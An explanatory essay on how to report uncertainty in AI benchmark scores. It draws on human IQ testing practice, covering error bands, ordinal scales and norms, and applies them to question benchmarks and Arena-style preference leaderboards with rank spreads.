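# Error Bands, Ordinal Scores and IQ-Style Standard Scores for AI Benchmarks

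## How human ability tests report their scores

Researchers and developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is often just the percentage of correct answers. Psychologists have given people similar tests for over a century and have developed their own practices for reporting the results. They put an error band around a score, and they tie words such as "superior" to the particular test that produced it. Many of them also treat the score only as a ranking. Whether AI benchmarks should copy any of this depends on how it works for people, and a good deal of it works only because there is a large, fairly stable population of people to compare with.

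### From raw score to IQ

An ability test first produces a raw score, usually the number of items (questions or small tasks) that a person got right. A raw score means little by itself, since 33 right answers could be an excellent result or a poor one. To make scores interpretable, the publisher first tests a norm group, a sample chosen to represent the population that will later take the test. IQ tests compare each person with norm group members of about the same age. The Differential Ability Scales, a test battery for children, have a norm group of 3,480 English-speaking children aged from two and a half to just under eighteen.

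The publisher then measures how far a raw score x lies from the norm group's mean, in units of the standard deviation (SD, the typical spread around the mean), and changes the units:

z = (x − mean) / SD

IQ = 100 + 15z

The average member of the norm group gets a score of 100 by definition, and someone one standard deviation above average gets 115. Psychologists call this a deviation score. Any measured quantity can be converted this way. *Why it is not advisable to believe*, a teaching page from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, uses body height as its example. So the 100-and-15 format is not evidence that a test measures intelligence, or that it measures anything well.

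*Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of slides for a university course on testing, includes a table of 52 raw scores between 25 and 36, with a mean of about 29.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. If those scores came from the norm group (a real norm group would need far more), a raw score of 33 would give a z-score of about 1.08 and an IQ of 116.

IQ was originally a ratio. Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford–Binet test in 1916, divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age, hence the word "quotient". David Wechsler, whose first test appeared in 1939, popularised the deviation score, which all current IQ tests use. The meaning of a score also depends heavily on the norm group. Terman's included only white, American-born people, mostly from California, Nevada and Oregon, so a score of 100 meant average only for that group.

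The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* include rules for reporting test norms. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published the *Standards* since 1966 together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA), according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the committee that will revise it. The 2014 text, also available in Spanish as AERA, APA and NCME's *Estándares para Pruebas Educativas y Psicológicas* (2018), says norms must refer to clearly described populations, which should include the people with whom users will want to compare their own test-takers. Publishers must also report how they drew the sample, how many of those invited took part, when the testing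 happened and how precise the norms are.

### The error band

A person who takes a test and then an equivalent one a week later will probably get slightly different scores. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a person's true score, in classical test theory, as the average the person would get over many repetitions of the testing procedure. Lee and Harris rule out interpreting it as the person's "real" ability in some deeper sense. The measurement error on a given day is the difference between the observed score and the true score.

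Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Nobody ever sees a true score, so testers have to estimate reliability, for instance by giving the test twice or by comparing two halves of it, as *Conditional error variance in the WISC-IV* explains. If reliability is 0.96, the remaining 4% of the variance is error. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one person's score:

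SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For an IQ test with a reliability of 0.96, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √0.04, or 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 SEMs either side of the score, so a child who scores 112 gets an error band of about ±6 points, from 106 to 118. At a reliability of 0.90, the SEM is 4.7 points and the band is about ±9, from 103 to 121, so a drop of 0.06 in reliability makes the band more than 50% wider.

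People often misread these bands. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors*, an article in a psychology methods journal, traces many of the mistakes to authoritative books on measurement. Statistics How To's *Standard Error of Measurement (SEm)*, a popular tutorial, states without qualification that a person with a score of 100 and an SEM of 2 has a true score between 98 and 102. That band extends one SEM on each side of the score, and about a third of such bands miss the true score.

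Some manuals centre the band on an estimate of the true score instead of the score itself. A very high score is more likely to contain good luck than bad, so the best estimate lies a bit nearer the mean, at mean + reliability × (score − mean). For a score of 130 and a reliability of 0.90, the estimate is 127. The matching standard error is also slightly smaller, 15 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 4.5, and the 95% band runs from about 118 to 136, where the simpler method gives 121 to 139. The fourth edition of Wechsler's test for children, the WISC-IV, used this kind of standard error, according to Statistics How To. For a later long-running study, Terman recruited children with IQs above 140, and the 503 whom researchers retested at high-school age had dropped nine points on average. The correction would have helped there, because picking people for a high score produces some drop like this even if none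 of them has changed.

A single standard error of measurement (SEM) for a whole test is an average across score levels. Lee and Harris note that the error typically varies by level, so testers also compute a conditional SEM for each one. The conditional SEM matters most near a cutoff, where a point or two can change the decision.

More important, I think it is fair to say of any band, is which errors it leaves out.

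Anyone computing a test's reliability has to decide what counts as a repetition of the test, and Lee and Harris hold that no choice is correct in every case. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep the same rank order with different questions on a different day. If the investigator computes reliability from a single sitting, the calculation misses error due to differences between days, so reliability will probably look too high and the error too small.

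Data from the norming study of the KABC-II, a children's test, suggest how much variation an error band can leave out. One pupil, given the pseudonym Asher, scored 90 on the KABC-II, 95 on the WISC-III and 111 on the Woodcock–Johnson III. With an SEM of 3, the 95% bands around 90 and 111 are about nine points apart. Six of the twelve pupils had more than ten points between their highest and lowest scores, whereas an SEM of 3 alone would typically produce a gap of about five. Twelve pupils in an illustrative table are too few to estimate how often such gaps occur. Still, the three tests have different items and norm groups, and the SEM of one test does not include the variation that comes from using a different test.

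Bands also help in comparing two scores. In the teaching module *Standard Error of Measurement*, Harvill recommends them for comparing different people's scores or one person's own scores, but warns against over-interpreting approximate bands. Score reports often advise readers to treat overlapping bands as a sign of similar performance, as *How are subscores reported* describes. This rule is cautious because two independent errors partly cancel, making the standard error of a difference √2 times the SEM, not twice the SEM. With an SEM of 3, chance would produce a gap of more than about 8 points only 5% of the time, but two 95% bands overlap until the gap reaches nearly 12.

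Textbooks on IQ testing tell testers to always give the interval. The professional standards from AERA, APA and NCME are a little less strict. Whoever releases scores must explain in plain language what the test covers, what the scores represent, how precise they are and what they are for, and the standards mention error bands as one way to show the precision. Publishers should also supply the SEM in the units of every score they report, and near any cutoff.

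### Ranks, distances and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurements by what people can conclude from their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only order. The runner who came tenth beat the one who came fortieth, but their places do not show by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as mass or duration, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice as much as another.

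IQ is not a ratio scale, since no score stands for an absence of intelligence. It may not be an interval scale either, though it can look like one because the formula for z only shifts and stretches the raw scores. Equal differences in the number of right answers need not reflect equal differences in ability, and test publishers commonly discard the raw spacing. They find each raw score's rank in the norm group and assign it the z that has the same rank on a normal curve.

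For example, among the 52 scores from the course slides, a raw score of 33 has a percentile rank of 79 (the share of people below it, plus half of those tied). On a normal curve, that rank lies 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an IQ of 112, four points lower than the plain formula gave. Raw scores of 32, 33, 34, 35 and 36 become IQs of 110, 112, 117, 124 and 131. One more right answer adds two points at the bottom of that range and seven at the top, because this method takes the order of the people from the test but the distances between them from the normal curve.

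This is the main reason why many psychologists call IQ ordinal. If intelligence itself follows a normal curve, the fitted distances may be about right. With height, anyone can check the fit with a tape measure. Intelligence has no tape measure independent of the tests, so the bell shape of IQ scores is something that publishers put in, not something they discovered. (Some psychometricians hold that a suitable statistical model can extract an interval scale from right and wrong answers, and others dispute it.)

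Averaging IQs works tolerably well in practice, although it breaks Stevens's rule against taking means and standard deviations of ordinal data, which statisticians never generally accepted. Changing the spacing of the scale can reverse a comparison of averages. If one pair of pupils scores 90 and 110 and another pair scores 99 and 99, the first pair has the higher average, 100 against 99. If the upper part of the scale is compressed so that 110 becomes 106, the pupils' ranking stays the same, but the first pair's average drops to 98, below the second's. This reversal required averages only one point apart and very different spreads. With averages ten points apart, only a severe distortion of the scale would cause one. Regressions are similarly robust. If a researcher predicts school grades from IQ, a mild distortion changes the slope somewhat but preserves most of the predictive power.

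Comparisons of gains are much less safe. Rises from 85 to 95 and from 125 to 135 are both ten points, but the scale isn't built to make them equal amounts of improvement. Scores at the far ends need the same caution because very few members of the norm group scored there.

### Labels that belong to the test

Most publishers also attach category labels to ranges of scores, but the labels and boundaries differ between tests. A score of 112 is "high average" (110 to 119) on the WISC-V, the fifth edition of Wechsler's test for children. The same score is in the "average range" (85 to 115) on the KABC-II. The Stanford–Binet and the Differential Ability Scales (DAS-II) have their own schemes.

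| Score | WISC-V | KABC-II | Stanford–Binet 5 | DAS-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Very low | Below average | Borderline impaired or delayed | Low |
| 112 | High average | Average range | High average | Above average |
| 130 | Extremely high | Above average | Gifted or very advanced | Very high |

The row for 130 stands out because one publisher calls that standard score "extremely high" and another calls it "above average". The difference comes from the publishers' choice of labels, and nothing in the mathematics of testing prevents them from agreeing. Alan Kaufman, who co-wrote the KABC-II, called such classification systems "necessarily arbitrary" in a 2006 book with Elizabeth Lichtenberger. Psychologists are usually advised to name the test along with the label and to use that publisher's terms.

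Clinicians also differ in how they label the same score. In a 2008 survey, 110 board-certified neuropsychologists put a descriptive label on each of twelve standard scores from a memory test. They used an average of 14 different labels per score and agreed least about the low scores, where a word like "impaired" can be most harmful. The survey's lead author, Thomas Guilmette, later helped write the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology's 2020 proposal for a common vocabulary. He and two colleagues describe the survey and the proposal in the American Board of Professional Psychology's *A Summary of the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology Recommendations* (2024).

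A panel of 22 psychologists kept Wechsler's seven score ranges but changed some of the labels. From highest to lowest, the panel's labels are exceptionally high, above average, high average, average, low average, below average and exceptionally low. They describe how rare a score is without implying a diagnosis. The panel holds that "impaired" can describe a function or an ability but not a score. For tests on which nearly every healthy adult does well, the panel recommends reporting percentiles. It gives all scores at or above the 25th percentile on these tests a single description, such as "within normal limits", because a test built to detect deficits cannot identify exceptional performance.

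The recommendations are not binding, even on the academy's own members. *The interpretation and communication neuropsychological test scores* (2025), by a group of French-speaking neuropsychologists, still found no consensus on terms or on the threshold for calling a score abnormal. A common vocabulary would solve only part of the problem, because the scores themselves differ between tests. Under the academy's labels, Asher would still be "average" on two tests and "high average" on the third.

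### Renorming and the Flynn effect

Norms go out of date. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the results of Americans who had taken two IQ tests with norms from different years. They tended to score higher on the test with the earlier norms, which meant that the earlier norm group had performed less well. Flynn put the total gain between 1932 and 1978 at nearly 14 points, or about three points a decade. Researchers have since found similar gains in many countries, though in some of them scores later stopped rising or fell. They still disagree about the causes of this Flynn effect.

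If average performance rises by three points a decade, the average person scores 106 twenty years after a test is normed. When the publisher renorms the test by drawing a new sample and setting its mean to 100, a person whose performance has not changed scores six points lower. That difference can decide a legal case where a law attaches consequences to a score near 70.

The AERA, APA and NCME standards make the publisher responsible for renorming a test often enough to keep interpretations accurate while it remains in print. Under the same standards, users must avoid outdated norms. If a testing programme instead keeps its scale fixed while the population changes, users must stop interpreting the old mean as average performance.

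Renorming keeps 100 at the current average but prevents direct comparison of scores from different decades, while a fixed scale allows that comparison but lets the average move away from 100. Either drawback is tolerable for human tests because the average drifts slowly. At Flynn's rate, it moves by about three points, roughly one SEM on a good test, in the eleven years between the WISC-IV (2003) and the WISC-V (2014), whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

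## Accuracy on a question benchmark: what the error band covers

An IQ test's standard error of measurement depends on the test's reliability, which testers estimate from the results of many people. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI systems, but a benchmark score can have an error band without such a sample. A benchmark of 1,000 questions produces 1,000 results for a single model, and a developer can use those results alone to estimate how much the average would change with a different set of questions.

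### The standard error of a percentage

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked this out for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, most of which nobody has written. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the model's score on the whole population. If the model gets a share p of n questions right:

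standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% band = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For a model that gets 68% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. The band is therefore about ±3 points, from 65% to 71%. With 100 questions it would be ±9 points. Halving the band takes four times as many questions.

Benchmark questions are seldom chosen at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17% used random sampling for any of their questions. About 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27% took some of them that way. Relying on easily available data can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that suit mental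 arithmetic, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

Strictly, Miller's band applies to other questions someone might have collected in the same way, and a user may have different questions in mind. IQ test publishers, by contrast, first choose a population of people and then sample from it.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes the questions are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so 16 questions about one passage carry less information than 16 questions about different passages.

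Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists already use. It adds a term for how strongly results within a group are correlated. A group counts as a single question if its results always agree, and the ordinary formula is right if they are unrelated. With Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has the same school maths problems in many languages. It hardly changed the standard error on RACE-H, another reading test.

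In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect of having few groups, using GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded one model's score on each draw. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% band was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

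Clustering helped less than one might hope. Resampling whole templates, which is a version of the same idea, raised the coverage to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation ρ between problems from the same template on other data, and then widening the ordinary band by a factor from survey statistics:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

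Here m is the number of problems per template. With ρ = 0.74 and m = 10, the band becomes 2.8 times as wide. This correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the groupings that Qiu tried. (It worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.)

The correlation varies a lot between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and its ρ is only about 0.04. The public results of ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict how grouping would affect the error band of a typical new system. So developers can often plan the size of the band before paying for a test.

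### Comparing two models

Suppose one model gets 68% and another gets 71% on the same 1,000 questions. If the analyst treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.4²), about 2.1 points. The band around the 3-point gap runs from −1 to +7, so the models could be equally good.

But the models answered the same questions, so an analyst who has the individual results can narrow the band. Suppose the models differed on 150 questions, with only the stronger model right on 90 and only the weaker model right on 60. The standard error of the difference is then 1.2 points, and the band runs from 0.6 to 5.4, which excludes zero. Comparing question by question removes the luck of drawing an easy or hard set, which affects both models. The band narrows only if the models tend to miss the same questions. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about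 420 questions and the paired band would be no narrower than the unpaired one.

Miller recommends the paired method wherever possible, but detecting a small difference still takes many questions. In one of Miller's examples, which uses paired results and assumes no randomness in the answers, an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference requires about 970 independent questions. A 1-point difference would require nine times as many.

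*evalci* (Chandrahas, July 2026) applied significance tests to an existing ranking of nine models. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, came from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, enough that some gaps will look significant by chance. Chandrahas therefore used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are more of them.

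After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |

I would not conclude from this that the three pairs are tied. Each gap would pass the usual 5% test by itself, and after correction all three narrowly failed it, with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas also had only the total scores and so could not use the paired method. With question-level results, some or all of the three gaps might well be significant, and Chandrahas accordingly calls the count of three an upper bound. The better lesson is that a developer who publishes only totals leaves everyone else with wider bands than necessary. (Leaderboards that rank models by human preference can also put bands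 on the ranks themselves.)

### Small benchmarks

Hard questions take a lot of work to write, so many newer benchmarks are small. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems. The ordinary formula for the error band works badly at these sizes.

Take a model that gets 27 out of 30 questions right. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points, and the band runs from 79% to 101%. If the model gets all 30 right, the result is worse, because p(1 − p) is zero and the band has no width at all. A model whose true accuracy is 95% will get a perfect score on such a test about 21% of the time, and each time the formula will give it a band of exactly 100%. (The same thing happens at 0%, which matters for safety tests that find no failures.)

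The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It consists of every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score. The test of whether a value t is plausible uses the standard error that would apply if t were true, √(t(1 − t) / n), instead of the one calculated from the observed score. For 27 out of 30, the Wilson interval is 74% to 97%, which correctly extends much further below 90% than above it. For 680 out of 1,000, it differs from the ordinary band by only about a tenth of a point.

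A simple Bayesian method gives nearly the same answer. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 27 right and 3 wrong, the 95% credible interval is 74% to 96%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy is known. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the ordinary formula for large samples.) They picked 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The ordinary 95% bands contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap bands, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either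 for a single model's score, and Bayesian methods for grouped questions and comparisons between models.

The shortfall at 100 questions is fairly modest, with about one band in 13 missing the true accuracy when one in 20 should. The simulations also favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same even spread that the method starts from. But when Bowyer and colleagues checked other spreads, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to keep using the ordinary formula on small benchmarks.

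*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports newer simulations for tests of 15 to 100 questions, partly with real benchmark results. The simulations support the Wilson interval for single scores and the warning against bootstrapping. For paired comparisons of right and wrong answers, however, Bonett and Price's method had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster.

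*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents software for tests that may have fewer than 20 results each. The software fits one Bayesian model to all the results together, with repeated attempts grouped under questions, questions under topics and topics under broader domains. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore pulls down the estimate for another. This resembles the correction of very high IQ scores towards the mean and has a similar drawback, because it understates the ability of an AI model that really is exceptional at one topic. The user also has to choose starting assumptions and check that the Bayesian model fits the data, which is much more work than computing a Wilson interval.

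### Running the same test again

A model is easier to retest than a person. People may remember the questions from the first test, so psychologists often need an equivalent form, which makes it hard to tell whether a score changed because of the new questions or because the person performed differently that day. A developer can give a model the same question a hundred times, each time with no record of earlier attempts. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers will differ.

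With K answers to each question, Miller splits the variance of the score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + run-to-run variance / K) / n

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the run-to-run part of the error band. A common mistake is to count five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent results, which makes the band too narrow. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure and can increase the variation between questions.

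The variance an error band should include depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Those questions are fixed, so the band should include only run-to-run noise. Generalized accuracy is how well the model would do on all questions of that kind, so the band must also include the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

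One of Miller's examples shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model's chance of success varies evenly across questions, from hopeless to certain. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, the 95% bands are:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |
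| 5 | ±1.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| 20 | ±0.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| No limit | 0 | ±1.8 points |

A developer can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly with enough reruns, but the band for generalized accuracy never falls below ±1.8 points without new questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence that one is better in general is weak. The ordinary formula from the start of this section gives a valid band for generalized accuracy but too wide a band for benchmark accuracy.

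NIST's report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. Such a model estimates how capable each AI system is and how difficult each question is, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. When NIST tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the simple averages, but the bands were narrower. The narrower bands depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

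Separating the two kinds of variation also shows how consistently a model answers, which its score doesn't show. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. They tended to be consistently right or wrong on each word problem about small tables, but their answers to the same question varied more from run to run when they had to judge whether an argument was logically valid.

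Princeton University researchers ran each task five times. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two systems with equal accuracy can fail very differently. Users can avoid giving a system the tasks it always fails, but they can't do this if it fails at different tasks each time.

Reruns can get expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, cites an experiment that ran each of six configurations ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The paper reports that, according to the experiment's power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Even 36 runs would establish the gain only on those 500 tasks.

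### How often developers report a band

Most benchmark papers have not reported error bands. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the differences in the other articles were not necessarily all noise. Many would be large enough to remain statistically significant under any test. The review stops at 2024 and covers papers that present benchmarks, not the reports that developers publish with new models.

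There is less evidence on developers' own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three reports from spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three included some version of a test on troubleshooting virology experiments, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse.

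Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Each run of an agent benchmark is expensive, which is another possible reason for omitting error bands. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, that report scores without formal confidence intervals.

When AI companies draw error bars, they often make them too short. Arawjo notes in the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that the bars usually extend one standard error each way and often have no label. Such a bar is about half as long as a 95% band and misses the true value as often as a one-SEM band around an IQ score does. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which presents guidance from several governments' AI institutes, now asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources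 of error.

### Errors that the band leaves out

A sceptic could object that sampling error is the smallest part of the problem. It is easy to calculate, but other errors can be much larger, and adding questions does not reduce them.

One is contamination. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will overstate how well it does on new questions. Benchmarks that reuse older material are especially at risk, and 38% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

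The error band also doesn't account for faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% in the maths part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. (Invalid must mean more than a wrong answer key, since models have scored above 90% on GSM8K.) Even a few wrong answers in the key can put a model's true accuracy outside the band. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 answers in the key are wrong and that a model answers 90% of all the questions correctly. If it never matches a wrong answer in the key, it scores about 86.4%, with a band from 84.3% to 88.5%.

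The largest errors may come from the test setup: the instructions, tools, number of attempts and answer format. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the virology test when it had to pick one correct answer. When it had to find all the correct answers, the method the test's makers recommend, it scored 44%, as Reed and colleagues describe. The set of questions also differed slightly. Sampling error alone would produce a band of ±15 points around 59% only if a benchmark had about 40 questions.

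A setup can also hide a real difference. OpenAI's older o1 matched o3's 59% in the first format but got only 35% in the second. Error bands around the two 59% scores would not have suggested this difference. Readers often cannot check the setup either. In Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a large public collection, 78% of the results leave out at least one relevant setup detail.

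I think the sceptic is right about the sizes but wrong to conclude that the band is not worth reporting. It shows the minimum uncertainty. If a 2-point lead could easily be due to the choice of questions, nobody needs to investigate contamination to know that the lead is weak evidence. It also costs almost nothing, since anyone can compute a basic band from the score and the number of questions. And some of the larger errors partly cancel when two models take the same test in the same way: a wrong answer key usually costs both of them points. (Contamination is an exception, because one model may have seen the questions and the other not.)

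A narrow band can make a score look more trustworthy than it is. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a score of 90% has a band of only ±0.5 points, but a few percent of faulty questions could shift the score by much more than that. A label that says what the band includes would help, for instance "95% interval for the choice of questions, one run, standard setup".

Developers can include some of the other errors in the band. For example, they could repeat a benchmark with several reasonable wordings of the instructions and count the differences in score as another source of variation. Combining o3's two virology results this way would make little sense, because picking one correct answer and finding all of them are different tasks. Reporting the two scores side by side would be more informative than reporting an average of about 52% with a wide band.

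## Preference leaderboards: ranks with error bands

A question benchmark needs an answer key, but many chatbot requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no single right answer. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site had collected about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). Most readers look at a model's rank, so they need an error band for the rank as well as the score.

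### From votes to ratings

A model's share of votes won would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every AI model a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena converts them to a scale borrowed from Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

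P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 25-point lead over another wins about 54% of their comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 0.54. With a 100-point lead, it wins 64%.

Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of these predictions, so the zero is arbitrary. But a 25-point gap means the same odds anywhere on the scale, so Arena's ratings form an interval scale if the Bradley–Terry model is right. One of the model's assumptions is that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This may not hold when voters care about different things on different prompts.

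### Arena's ranks and rank spreads

LMArena publishes the software behind the leaderboard, which computes a 95% confidence interval for each rating. Since November 2025, Arena has used these intervals to report two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place when all models are sorted by score, with no ties. The rank spread is a range:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

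worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,512 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507. The leader's 7-point advantage over second place means winning 51% of comparisons between the two.

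That overview leaves out the error bands, but a detailed table from Arena includes them. These rows come from a version shortly before Gemini 4 Neon joined:

| Raw rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
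| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 23 | OpenAI | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The last two models have the same score, but the Moonshot model has a tenth as many votes and its rank is twice as uncertain. The spreads are also wider in the middle of the table, where more models have similar scores. An error of ±4 points can move a model many places there, but hardly any at the top.

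### When two bands overlap

The first and third models in the table have overlapping bands, 1516 to 1536 and 1505 to 1517. If we compare only these two, there is still fairly good evidence that the first is better. Their scores differ by 15 points. As with two IQ scores, independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error for the difference is ±√(10² + 6²), or about ±12 points. The 95% band for the difference is therefore 3 to 27, which excludes zero.

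Arena defines ties even more loosely, counting two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The first and fourth models can both come third, so they count as tied even though their score bands don't touch. The fourth model can come third only if it is behind both Google models.

When every model answers the same prompts, a paired test is better still. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a former ranking of openly available models by benchmark accuracy. The paired test typically needed fewer than half as many questions as the unpaired formula to detect the same gap. Checking whether error bands overlap loses this advantage, which is why *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a paper on leaderboards that use an AI model as the judge, rejects the overlap rule. Its paired tests still could not distinguish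 the models in four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs on each ten-model leaderboard.

### Building an error band for a rank

Ranking hundreds of models is harder than comparing two. If 427 models each have a 95% interval, about 21 intervals will miss the true rating, and nobody knows which. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) warn that ranks derived from separate intervals are generally invalid. The resulting rank ranges can be too wide or too narrow, depending on how the true strengths are spaced.

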